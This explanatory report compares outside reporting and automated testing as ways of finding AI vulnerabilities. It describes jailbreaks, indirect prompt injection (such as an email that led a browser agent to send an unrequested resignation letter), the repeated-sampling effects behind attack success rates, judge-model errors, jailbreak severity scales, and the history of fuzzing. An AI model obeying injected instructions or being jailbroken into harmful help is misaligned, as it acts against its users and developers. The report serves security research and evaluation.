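# Crowd-sourced versus automated discovery of failures in deployed AI systems: which finds more real vulnerabilities

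## What are the two ways of finding failures in a deployed AI system?

The developer of a deployed AI system learns of its failures in two main ways. People outside the company report failures they run into or go looking for, and the company's own automated tests also find failures.

In 2026, Check Point, an outside security company, found a way around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI had added that June to keep private data from leaking out of conversations. The bypass used an unrelated feature that previews web pages inside the chat. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a failure that the company found through its own testing. OpenAI trained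 an AI model to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser, and the model devised an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

### Failures, vulnerabilities and attacks

A failure is any output or action of a deployed system that its developer or users would judge wrong or harmful. A vulnerability is a failure that someone can trigger on purpose to cause harm or bypass a safeguard. For example, a chatbot that flatters a user into a bad decision has failed, but the flattery is a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it.

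Publications use different terms for AI failures. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report problems with AI, uses "flaw" for the widest category and "incident" for an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems from outside, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Under this policy, a security vulnerability is a reproducible problem that almost everyone agrees is undesirable, that a malicious person could soon use to do concrete harm, and that has a specific technical fix. Behavioural flaws include sycophancy, manipulation and most weak safeguards. Transluce generally warns the developer about a security vulnerability before publishing, but decides case by case whether to give notice of a behavioural flaw.

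Two kinds of attack recur in the evidence. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards and obtain help it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. The second kind of attack, prompt injection, exploits the way AI products prioritize instructions. They rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything the model reads on a web page. A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides a higher-priority one. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the instruction in the conversation itself. In an indirect one, the attacker hides it in material the model reads while working, as with the resignation email.

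*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection by whom the attacker is working against. In a jailbreak, a user works against the model's designer, whereas in prompt injection, a bad actor works against the user. This distinction fits indirect injection well but direct injection less well, since a user who overrides the developer's instructions is doing something close to a jailbreak.

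### Who reports failures from outside

Ordinary users are by far the largest group. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings its makers never considered. But users' discoveries may not reach the developer, so the number of reports it receives is a poor guide to how many failures users encounter. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that even experienced researchers often do not know where to send a report, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels and found that only three accepted anonymous reports, and that the number of required questions ranged from four to about twenty.

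Developers pay bounty hunters for valid vulnerability reports under a standing offer, and its terms influence what the hunters look for. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that fall outside the usual definition of a security vulnerability. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, for which the company runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. In November, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI was raising its rewards to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.

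Contest entrants attack a set target for a set time. At the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention, they tried to make one language model depart from its model card, the document that describes how the model and its guardrails should behave. The organisers used the model card because no standard definition of a flaw existed, according to CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Because language models give varying answers to the same prompt, entrants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. A team of judges assessed the reports by hand over the weekend.

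Independent researchers, who include academics, nonprofits and security firms, choose their own targets. In July 2026, three researchers at the firm Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach the company's internal code. They got in through OpenAI's discussion forum, which another company hosts and which OpenAI's bug bounty rules explicitly excluded. A bounty hunter who kept to those rules would not have taken that route, but a criminal might have. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) says that OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers' report and later paid them $6,500. OpenAI said the award recognised only the flaw on its own side.

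Developers also invite outsiders to red-team a system, which means attacking it with permission to find its vulnerabilities. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms among the people who do this work. The company's staff generally choose the initial areas to test. The outsiders then refine or widen these areas, but they start from the developer's idea of what might go wrong.

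### Forms of automated testing

Automated testing uses a program or an AI model to search for failures, without a person writing each test. The simplest form is a fixed test set, a list of prompts that a program gives to each new version of a model, scoring the responses. Such a list is easy to rerun and makes it easy to compare versions, but it becomes outdated. Nasr and colleagues tested attacks on a set of scenarios, each a fixed test situation with a defined goal for the attacker. A fixed set of old attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios, while the more than 500 participants in their online contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

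A fuzzer, a tool from ordinary software testing, feeds a program a very large number of generated inputs and checks for crashes or other signs of error. The crash is the oracle, the rule or judge that determines whether a test has revealed a failure. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice does not crash, so its testers need a different oracle, often another AI model.

An attacker model is an AI model prompted or trained to find attacks on another model, the target. It sends an attempt, reads the response and tries again. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a set-up in which Gemini models act as both attackers and judges. Google used this set-up alongside human red-teamers and fixed evaluations, and looked for unhelpful answers as well as unsafe ones.

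Automated monitoring checks for failures while a system is in live use. OpenAI looks for signs of real attacks across its products and has its attacker model imitate the techniques used. Monitoring is hard to classify as purely crowd-sourced or purely automated, because a program detects the failure but someone outside the company caused it.

### Inside or outside, by hand or by machine

"Crowd versus automated" conflates two distinctions: whether the finder works inside or outside the developer, and whether the search is manual or automated. All four combinations exist. Ahmad and colleagues separate the two, classifying methods as manual, automated or mixed, and testers as internal or external. By 2024, OpenAI was using outside experts for both manual and automated testing, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

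| | By hand | By machine |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | Staff red-teamers | The developer's attacker model |
| Outside the developer | A user who reports a fault | An outside researcher running an AI agent |

Staff red-teamers can start before outsiders have access and can test areas that trade secrets or legal limits close to outsiders. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained to attack its other models and does not release, is the best-documented example of a developer's attacker model. A user who sees ChatGPT give harmful advice and reports it through OpenAI's content-report form is testing the system manually from outside the company, though probably without thinking of it as testing.

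Outsiders can also use automated tools, a combination that the usual contrast between crowd-sourced and automated discovery leaves out. Codewall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, pointed an AI agent at Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal chatbot. According to Codewall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no credentials, no insider knowledge and no human in the loop, and gained full access to the production database within two hours. Codewall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the job cost $20 in tokens (the units in which AI companies bill for their models), and that McKinsey's own tools and hired testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. McKinsey fixed the flaw within hours and said it had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized person had accessed client data. The Decoder cites a commentator who thinks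 the vulnerability was probably serious but that Codewall, which had a product to sell, overstated what it had demonstrated.

Manual and automated discovery also overlap more than the table suggests. The Hacktron researchers chose the forum as a target themselves, then used Anthropic's Claude models to examine the software behind it.

In a test that OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes, human red-teamers and GPT-Red each attacked the same model, GPT-5.1, with indirect prompt injections. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%, so the automated attacker did far better than the human ones on that task. The test provides much less evidence about how insiders compare with outsiders, because both GPT-Red and the people worked through scenarios that somebody had already written down, and an outsider's report may concern a situation that nobody thought to include.

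Some of an automated attacker's advantage may also come from being run by the company that built the target. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a product. Few outsiders could match that. The model that attacked Atlas could read the target's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to external users. OpenAI calls this access an asymmetric advantage.

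In the Lilli case, by contrast, an automated tool found the flaw. But McKinsey already had automated tools, and Codewall says it also tried a widely used scanner, which missed the flaw, so automation alone doesn't explain the discovery. The tool that succeeded was better, and someone outside the company had decided to aim it at Lilli.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, proposes measuring separately how efficiently a tester searches a given list of harms and how fast new kinds of harm are added to the list. Gaikwad argues that automation is more efficient at searching, but that widening the list takes evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developer's. In a small experiment, Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and got no unsafe responses in English. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba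 and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe responses out of 375. The exact rates deserve little trust because software translated the requests and scored the responses, and no native speaker checked either.

Gaikwad, an independent researcher, ran the whole test automatically on one computer in about two hours. Gaikwad's contribution as an outsider was deciding to try Yoruba. CSET made a similar point after the DEF CON contest, that an automation framework cannot decide which failures to look for. Attacker models can still find new strategies, and OpenAI says the one it built for Atlas used some that appeared in neither its human red-teaming nor its outside reports. But those strategies led to harms OpenAI already had in mind, while Gaikwad's argument concerns harms the developer has not thought of. A developer's own staff could also think of trying Yoruba, but whether they have such ideas as often as outsiders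 do is an empirical question.

That evidence has to show four things about each way of searching. The first is how many distinct vulnerabilities it finds, not counting variants of the same one. The second is how serious they are, where a rude reply ranks low and a stranger gaining access to the company's code ranks high. The third is how early it finds them, whether before release or after two years in service, and whether before or after a criminal does. The fourth is how much the search costs, which is hard to compare. Codewall's $20 excludes the cost of building the agent, and Hacktron's $6,500 is what OpenAI paid, which may be far from what the work was worth. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether a defence could be broken at all, so their results don't show how cheaply someone could break one.

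## What counts as a real vulnerability, and how are finds counted?

Before we can say that one search method finds more vulnerabilities than another, we have to decide what to count. In the invented example below, four teams attack the same AI system using the same 100 scenarios.

| Team | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Distinct flaws | Total weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
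| A | 5,000 | 20 | 2, both low | 2 |
| B | 400 | 70 | 4, all low | 4 |
| C | 90 | 35 | 40, all low | 40 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 1, critical | 125 |

In the last column, a low-severity flaw scores one point and a critical flaw scores 125. Each team leads in one column. Team A ran a program that repeated two tricks thousands of times, and Team B got four tricks to work across most of the scenarios. Team C found 40 small weaknesses, and Team D found one serious flaw and little else. A developer listing repairs would learn most from Team C, but one worried about a catastrophe would prefer Team D.

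Someone also has to decide whether a find is real. Anthropic points out that in ordinary software, a proof of concept shows only that an attacker can reach a bug, not that the attacker could do any harm with it. ExploitBench, a test of how well language models exploit software flaws, therefore splits the work of building an exploit into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one. A chatbot can likewise comply with a forbidden request but give an answer too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. This is still a vulnerability, because the attacker got past a safeguard, but it may not be dangerous.

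### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the usual measure in published red-teaming studies. It can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works, and the two figures can differ greatly.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.5%, 139 attempts give about a 50% chance of success, and 460 give about 90%. When p is 8.5%, eight attempts give about a 50% chance. For small values of p, the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance is roughly 0.7 divided by p.

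In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker would need about 50 attempts for a 50% chance of success against Astra, according to the formula, and about 12 against Neon. After 100 attempts, the chances would be about 76% for Astra and nearly 100% for Neon. Astra therefore looks four times as safe as Neon when one attempt is counted, but only somewhat safer when 100 are.

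Real attempts are not independent, which can make the formula's estimate too high or too low. Some requests are much easier to get through than others. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 392 attempts at each will break about 98% of the requests. If instead one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but 392 attempts at each will break only 1% of them. Using an average rate in the formula therefore tends to overstate how many requests will be broken. Repeating near-identical attempts has a similar effect, because a safety classifier that flags the first one will probably flag the next hundred.

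An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. The developer can also learn from these attempts. Anthropic, for example, reviews past usage for patterns of misuse, so someone who needs 460 attempts may lose their account before finishing.

Measuring the cost of an attack avoids having to choose a number of attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would need to spend to jailbreak each model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under the same test conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Developers can learn more about real attackers from a price than from a success rate, but the price measures how hard a model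 is to break, not how many flaws it has.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from some population of goals, under stated conditions and by a stated test of success. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate estimates its probability accurately. In medicine, comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate would not show which is better. Similarly, red-teaming comparisons need the same goals, the same number of attempts, the same way of pooling those attempts, and a judge whose errors do not favour either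 side.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two automated jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' own method, which varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests. The other method, GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on 31%. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG refined its string over 500 steps and then got one response. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries would be 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 strings it produced along the way had worked.

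They then ran their own version of the experiment, taking 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest levels of randomness, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the responses became more random. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. Most of the gain that Huang and colleagues had attributed to the settings came from repeated tries.

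Repeating an unmodified request can work nearly as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 tries at a request but sending the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times, at a high level of randomness, 83% of them got through at least once. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks in Chu's study scored below 60% on that model.

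The goals themselves may be poorly chosen. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering it wouldn't break a developer's rules under any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be plainly acceptable. A model that answers the two acceptable requests has not failed, even if its answers raise the measured success rate.

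The same problems affect comparisons between crowds and machines. The 100% success rate in Nasr and colleagues' contest pooled every contestant's attempts, so it isn't comparable to the rate of a single attacker with a few hundred tries. A comparison would have to match the number of attempts, the hours or the money spent. A single report of a new kind of failure is valuable without a success rate, so these problems don't affect red-teaming that aims only to find examples, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge.

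### Mistakes by automated judges

An attacker model can make far more attempts than people could read, so another AI model usually classifies each one as a success or a failure. This judge can miss real successes or count failures as successes. If α is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes the judge recognises, and F is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate will on average be Tα + F(1 − α).

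Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% if the judge's true positive rate (T) is 76% and its false positive rate (F) is 16% on the first system, while T is 90% and F is 30% on the second. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference because it is the same on both systems.

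False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare, as they are with well-defended models. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of real successes and wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes. If the true success rate is 1%, the measured rate will be about 3.9%, and about three out of four reported finds will be false. An automated search that makes a million attempts would then produce about 30,000 false finds.

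The judges used to decide whether an attack succeeded can disagree enough to reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku went from looking safer to looking more vulnerable. Some judges may also overstate the success of certain types of attack. For example, strings of nonsense characters can confuse a target model into rambling, which some judges mistake for compliance.

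People can correct for these errors by checking a sample of the judge's decisions and using it to estimate T and F. If R is the measured rate, the true rate is (R − F)/(T − F), which gives 50% for both systems in the example. The sample has to include attempts the judge labeled as failures as well as successes, and each target and each kind of attack needs its own sample. The checkers also need a clear definition of success, since two people who disagree about what counts as harmful will get different values for T and F.

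Using several judge models is cheaper. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers automated attacks on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful goals. The researchers had the same five judge models check every apparent success and required at least four to agree. That should remove many false positives, but it cannot recover real successes that the first check missed, and the five models may make the same mistakes. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, compares each system's safety with and without an attack, using the same evaluators for both. This removes differences between judges, though a judge may still make more mistakes on responses to attacks than on ordinary ones.

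### When are two finds the same flaw?

In ordinary software, a rough test of whether two crashes have the same cause is to fix one and see whether the other still happens. This is harder with a language model, which has no faulty line of code to fix. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If reports stopped by the same fix count as one flaw, the total would depend on which fix the developer chose. A broad classifier could reduce 50 reports to a single flaw, while a narrower one would leave most of them separate.

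Gaikwad's experiment produced 35 unsafe responses in languages other than English. These could count as 35 flaws, as one flaw for each affected language, or as a single weakness in safety training outside English.

MLCommons (2026) offers a partial remedy, a taxonomy of single-prompt attacks. It sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns each to exactly one category, so two testers should label the same attack the same way. Counting categories stops a testing program from inflating its total by repeatedly rewording one trick. However, the count doesn't show how many flaws there are, because two attacks that work the same way may need different repairs, and the taxonomy leaves out the many attacks that unfold over a long conversation.

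A bounty's total also depends on what it accepts. Anthropic runs a bounty for universal jailbreaks, so its total will be small even if many narrow ones exist. OpenAI's safety bounty has a 50% success threshold, so a prompt injection that works 8.5% of the time would not qualify, even though an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. An automated test with no such threshold would count the same injection as a success, so automated testing would appear to have found a vulnerability that the crowd missed.

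### Anthropic's scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Even an accurate count of distinct flaws gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. In July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over how serious the Amazon find was, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale combines scores on four axes.

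| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak speeds up even expert attackers | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
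| Discoverability | The technique is already public | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while help with a database attack that common tutorials already explain rates CJS-0.

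In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak's score depends on the date. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool that many Java programs used, became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, the jailbreak would have rated as serious, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. Today the same find would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak.

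This makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix now, but it complicates comparisons between search methods. A jailbreak found in 2026 and scored again in 2028 may have dropped several levels, so a fair comparison would score every find as of the day it was made. The discoverability axis adds another bias, because a technique that Anthropic's own testers find and keep secret can score zero on it, while the same technique posted on social media gets the maximum score. A comparison of insiders with the public on this scale would therefore give the public more credit for an identical find, simply because it had been disclosed.

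Adding up severities also requires weights that the draft doesn't specify. Anthropic describes each level as several times more serious than the one below. The table of invented teams used a factor of five, so Team D's critical flaw, three levels above the low ones, was worth 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 points. With a factor of three, it would be worth 27, and Team C would win with its 40 low-severity flaws at one point each.

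### CVSS, and who should write the scale

Anthropic names the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual way of rating software flaws, as a precedent. CVSS dates from 2005 and scores each flaw from 0 to 10, which Sophos explains translates into five bands from "none" to "critical". According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the vendor first scores a reasonable worst case, and organisations using the software should then adjust the score to their own circumstances. The vendor's base score stays the same even when scanners become able to detect the flaw. CVSS is therefore more stable than Anthropic's scale for comparisons over time, but less informative about what an attacker gains today.

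Twenty years of use have also exposed weaknesses in CVSS. *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), a post by a maintainer of widely used internet transfer software, objects to scoring code that runs in countless different settings, and to public agencies filling in a score when the maintainer has not given one. The Resilient Cyber newsletter's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticizes CVSS for ignoring whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, and reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on it. Experts who spoke to CyberScoop still wanted to keep CVSS as an imperfect but quick guide to severity.

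Context matters at least as much for AI. Resilient Cyber argues that the same jailbreak is more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic's four axes leave out this context. They also cover only cyberattacks, so they can't be used to rate a failure such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

People who report flaws to AI developers are the most likely to object to developers writing the severity scale. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and has tested models for many developers before release, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the companies listen but dispute how severe a find is and decide on their own when to fix it. A developer that also controls the scale could more easily rate an embarrassing report as minor. Resilient Cyber compares developer-written scales to software vendors maintaining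 their own scoring systems, and would prefer a standards body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. Resilient Cyber's author helped found OWASP's rival scoring project and admits bias. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would instead have government agencies set hazard levels for AI models.

Developers have evidence that outsiders lack, including records of how a model is used and access to versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic drafted its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and invited criticism from academia, civil society and government. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that by November the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks based on capability gain, scope and ease of use. A shared scale from the Forum would prevent one developer from setting the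 terms alone, but it would not answer the objection that developers are grading themselves, because the Forum's members are AI companies.

0DIN, which buys jailbreaks through a bug bounty programme, scores them from 0 to 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The share of AI companies affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models affected for 15%, the range of subjects on which the technique works for 30%, and the quality of the output for 30%. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and produces output of 80% quality scores 6.95. The score doesn't account for what an attacker could already do with other tools, so a jailbreak that worked on every company's models but revealed only what scanners and textbooks already provide could score close to 10 with 0DIN and zero with Anthropic.

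## What has automated testing found in ordinary software, and what has it missed?

Automated testing works well on ordinary software because a crash is a clear failure. Programmers have tested software this way for more than 35 years, long enough to learn what the method finds and what it misses.

### From random characters to guided search

Fuzzing began by accident in the late 1980s, when a researcher was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to the researcher's commands, which crashed several basic UNIX programs. To test this effect systematically, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, wrote a program called fuzz that generated random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities such as text editors and mail programs. Depending on the version of UNIX, between 24.5% and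 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. Some of those versions were commercial products that had already been tested. One bug came from the same programming practice that had left a security hole for the Internet worm, an early piece of self-spreading malware.

Purely random inputs rarely get deep into a program. If a program misbehaves only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, a random input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of containing that value.

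Microsoft's SAGE, in use from 2007, calculates which inputs to try. It runs a program on a valid file and records each condition the file meets, for example that the fourth byte is not 7. It then reverses one condition, works out a file that satisfies the new set, and runs that file, which makes the program take a different path. Extensive random fuzzing had missed a critical flaw in how Windows reads animated cursors, which an outside researcher reported in December 2006. Starting from an ordinary cursor file, SAGE took under eight hours to produce one that triggered the flaw.

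*Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2016) reports that Microsoft ran this kind of fuzzing, with a tool called SAGE, on hundreds of Windows applications between 2007 and 2012, using over 400 machine-years. SAGE found a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Microsoft usually ran SAGE last, so its other tools had already missed those bugs.

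Solving for each new input is slow. Coverage-guided fuzzing is a cheaper compromise, which keeps the random changes but learns from them which inputs are worth developing. American Fuzzy Lop's *The afl-fuzz approach* describes the loop that one of the most popular fuzzers, AFL, follows:

1. The tester supplies a few sample inputs, such as small image files, and the fuzzer puts them in a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes the next input from the queue and trims it to the smallest version that makes the program behave the same way.
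3. It makes many altered copies, for instance by flipping bits or by deleting and repeating chunks.
4. It runs the program on each copy, recording which jumps the program makes from one block of code to another, and saves any copy that causes a crash.
5. If a copy causes a jump that no earlier input caused, the fuzzer adds that copy to the queue.
6. It returns to step 2.

Step 5 greatly reduces the guessing when a program checks the four-byte field one byte at a time. Each correct byte leads the program into new code, so the fuzzer keeps any input that gets one more byte right. If each try changes one of the four bytes at random in the best input so far, the fuzzer will need about 4,000 tries on average instead of billions. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, getting only some of them right leads to no new code, so the fuzzer has to guess the whole field at once unless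 the tester adds a way to track such comparisons.

Google has run coverage-guided fuzzers on open-source software since December 2016 through a free service called OSS-Fuzz. After five months it was trying 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, as Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. Many bugs found by fuzzers make a program crash or hang without exposing anyone's data, so the count of 50,000 is a poor guide to severity. Even so, no other method described so far has led to a comparable number of confirmed and repaired flaws.

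### Failures that do not crash

Miller and his colleagues counted a test as passed if the program ended normally, whatever it had printed. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss errors such as adding up a bill wrongly or accepting a forged signature, because the program still ends normally.

Testers can improve the oracle, the check that decides whether a program has failed. One way is to use sanitizers, tools that watch a running program and stop it when it accesses memory it should not, which exposes errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Testers can also write rules about the output, for example that two programs performing the same calculation must agree, but somebody has to think of each rule first. Chang and colleagues cite an arithmetic error in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, as a logic error that fuzzing caught.

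Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, became public in April 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message and claim that it was much longer. The server would send back the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords, and keep running. According to Schneier on Security's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), an unpaid volunteer made the mistake in 2011, and although thousands of large companies used the software, none reviewed the code after its release.

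Neel Mehta of Google's security team found Heartbleed around March 21, 2014, by reading the source code. Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014) quotes Mehta calling the review "laborious". Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found the same flaw independently in early April while updating the company's fuzzing tool. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* credits Safeguard, a new extension of that tool. Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug* says the company designed Safeguard to recognise kinds of vulnerability that earlier tests had missed.

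A person and an automated tool found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, after both kinds of search had missed it for years, so the case is not the win for one method that it is often said to be. Codenomicon's fuzzer could already send strange messages, and the new part was a way to detect that something had gone wrong. Both finders worked outside the OpenSSL project.

### Code and conditions that tests never reach

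A fuzzer can find flaws only in code that it runs. To fuzz a library, a tester writes a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's generated inputs to chosen parts of the library. The fuzzer doesn't test anything the harness never calls.

A GitHub researcher looked for flaws in projects that OSS-Fuzz had covered for years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux computers. OSS-Fuzz had been testing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two harnesses, which ran about 19% of its code. OpenSSL has 139 harnesses. Poppler, a PDF reader library, had around 60% coverage, but the critical flaw the researcher found there was in a separate library for an old document format. The OSS-Fuzz build left out that library, which the Linux document viewer installs by default.

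Some enrolled projects fail to build and receive no fuzzing, and their developers may not notice because they think of the project as "protected by Google". Broken harnesses also hide flaws. In 2026, the bug-hunting project FuzzingBrain repaired some harnesses and uncovered flaws, including one that had been in OpenSSL for 25 years, though the project rated it low in severity.

A fuzzer can also run a line of code without testing it under every condition. GitHub describes a web server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without finding an error, although one particular value of one field would make it divide by zero. To stay fast, fuzzers typically allow each input between 1 and 10 milliseconds, and AFL caps its inputs at about a megabyte. One flaw in the XML library libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes, and one in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger.

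The most serious failure of this kind concerned libwebp, the library that Chrome and many other programs use to display WebP images. In September 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, found an attack on the iPhone of an employee of a civil society organisation in Washington. Days later Google patched libwebp after a report from Apple, and warned that attackers could already exploit the flaw. Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* concludes that the iPhone attack probably used the same flaw.

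OSS-Fuzz had extensively fuzzed libwebp, including the faulty part. But an image could trigger the flaw only if it contained several internal tables that were all valid and as large as possible, followed by one with a particular defect. If a single bit was wrong, the library safely rejected the image. The fuzzer got much the same feedback from an image that was nearly right as from one that was nowhere near, so step 5 of the loop could not guide it towards the flaw. After the patch, Google released a new fuzzer aimed specifically at the code for these tables. The post's author ran it for a while on the old version of the library, and it still did not find the flaw.

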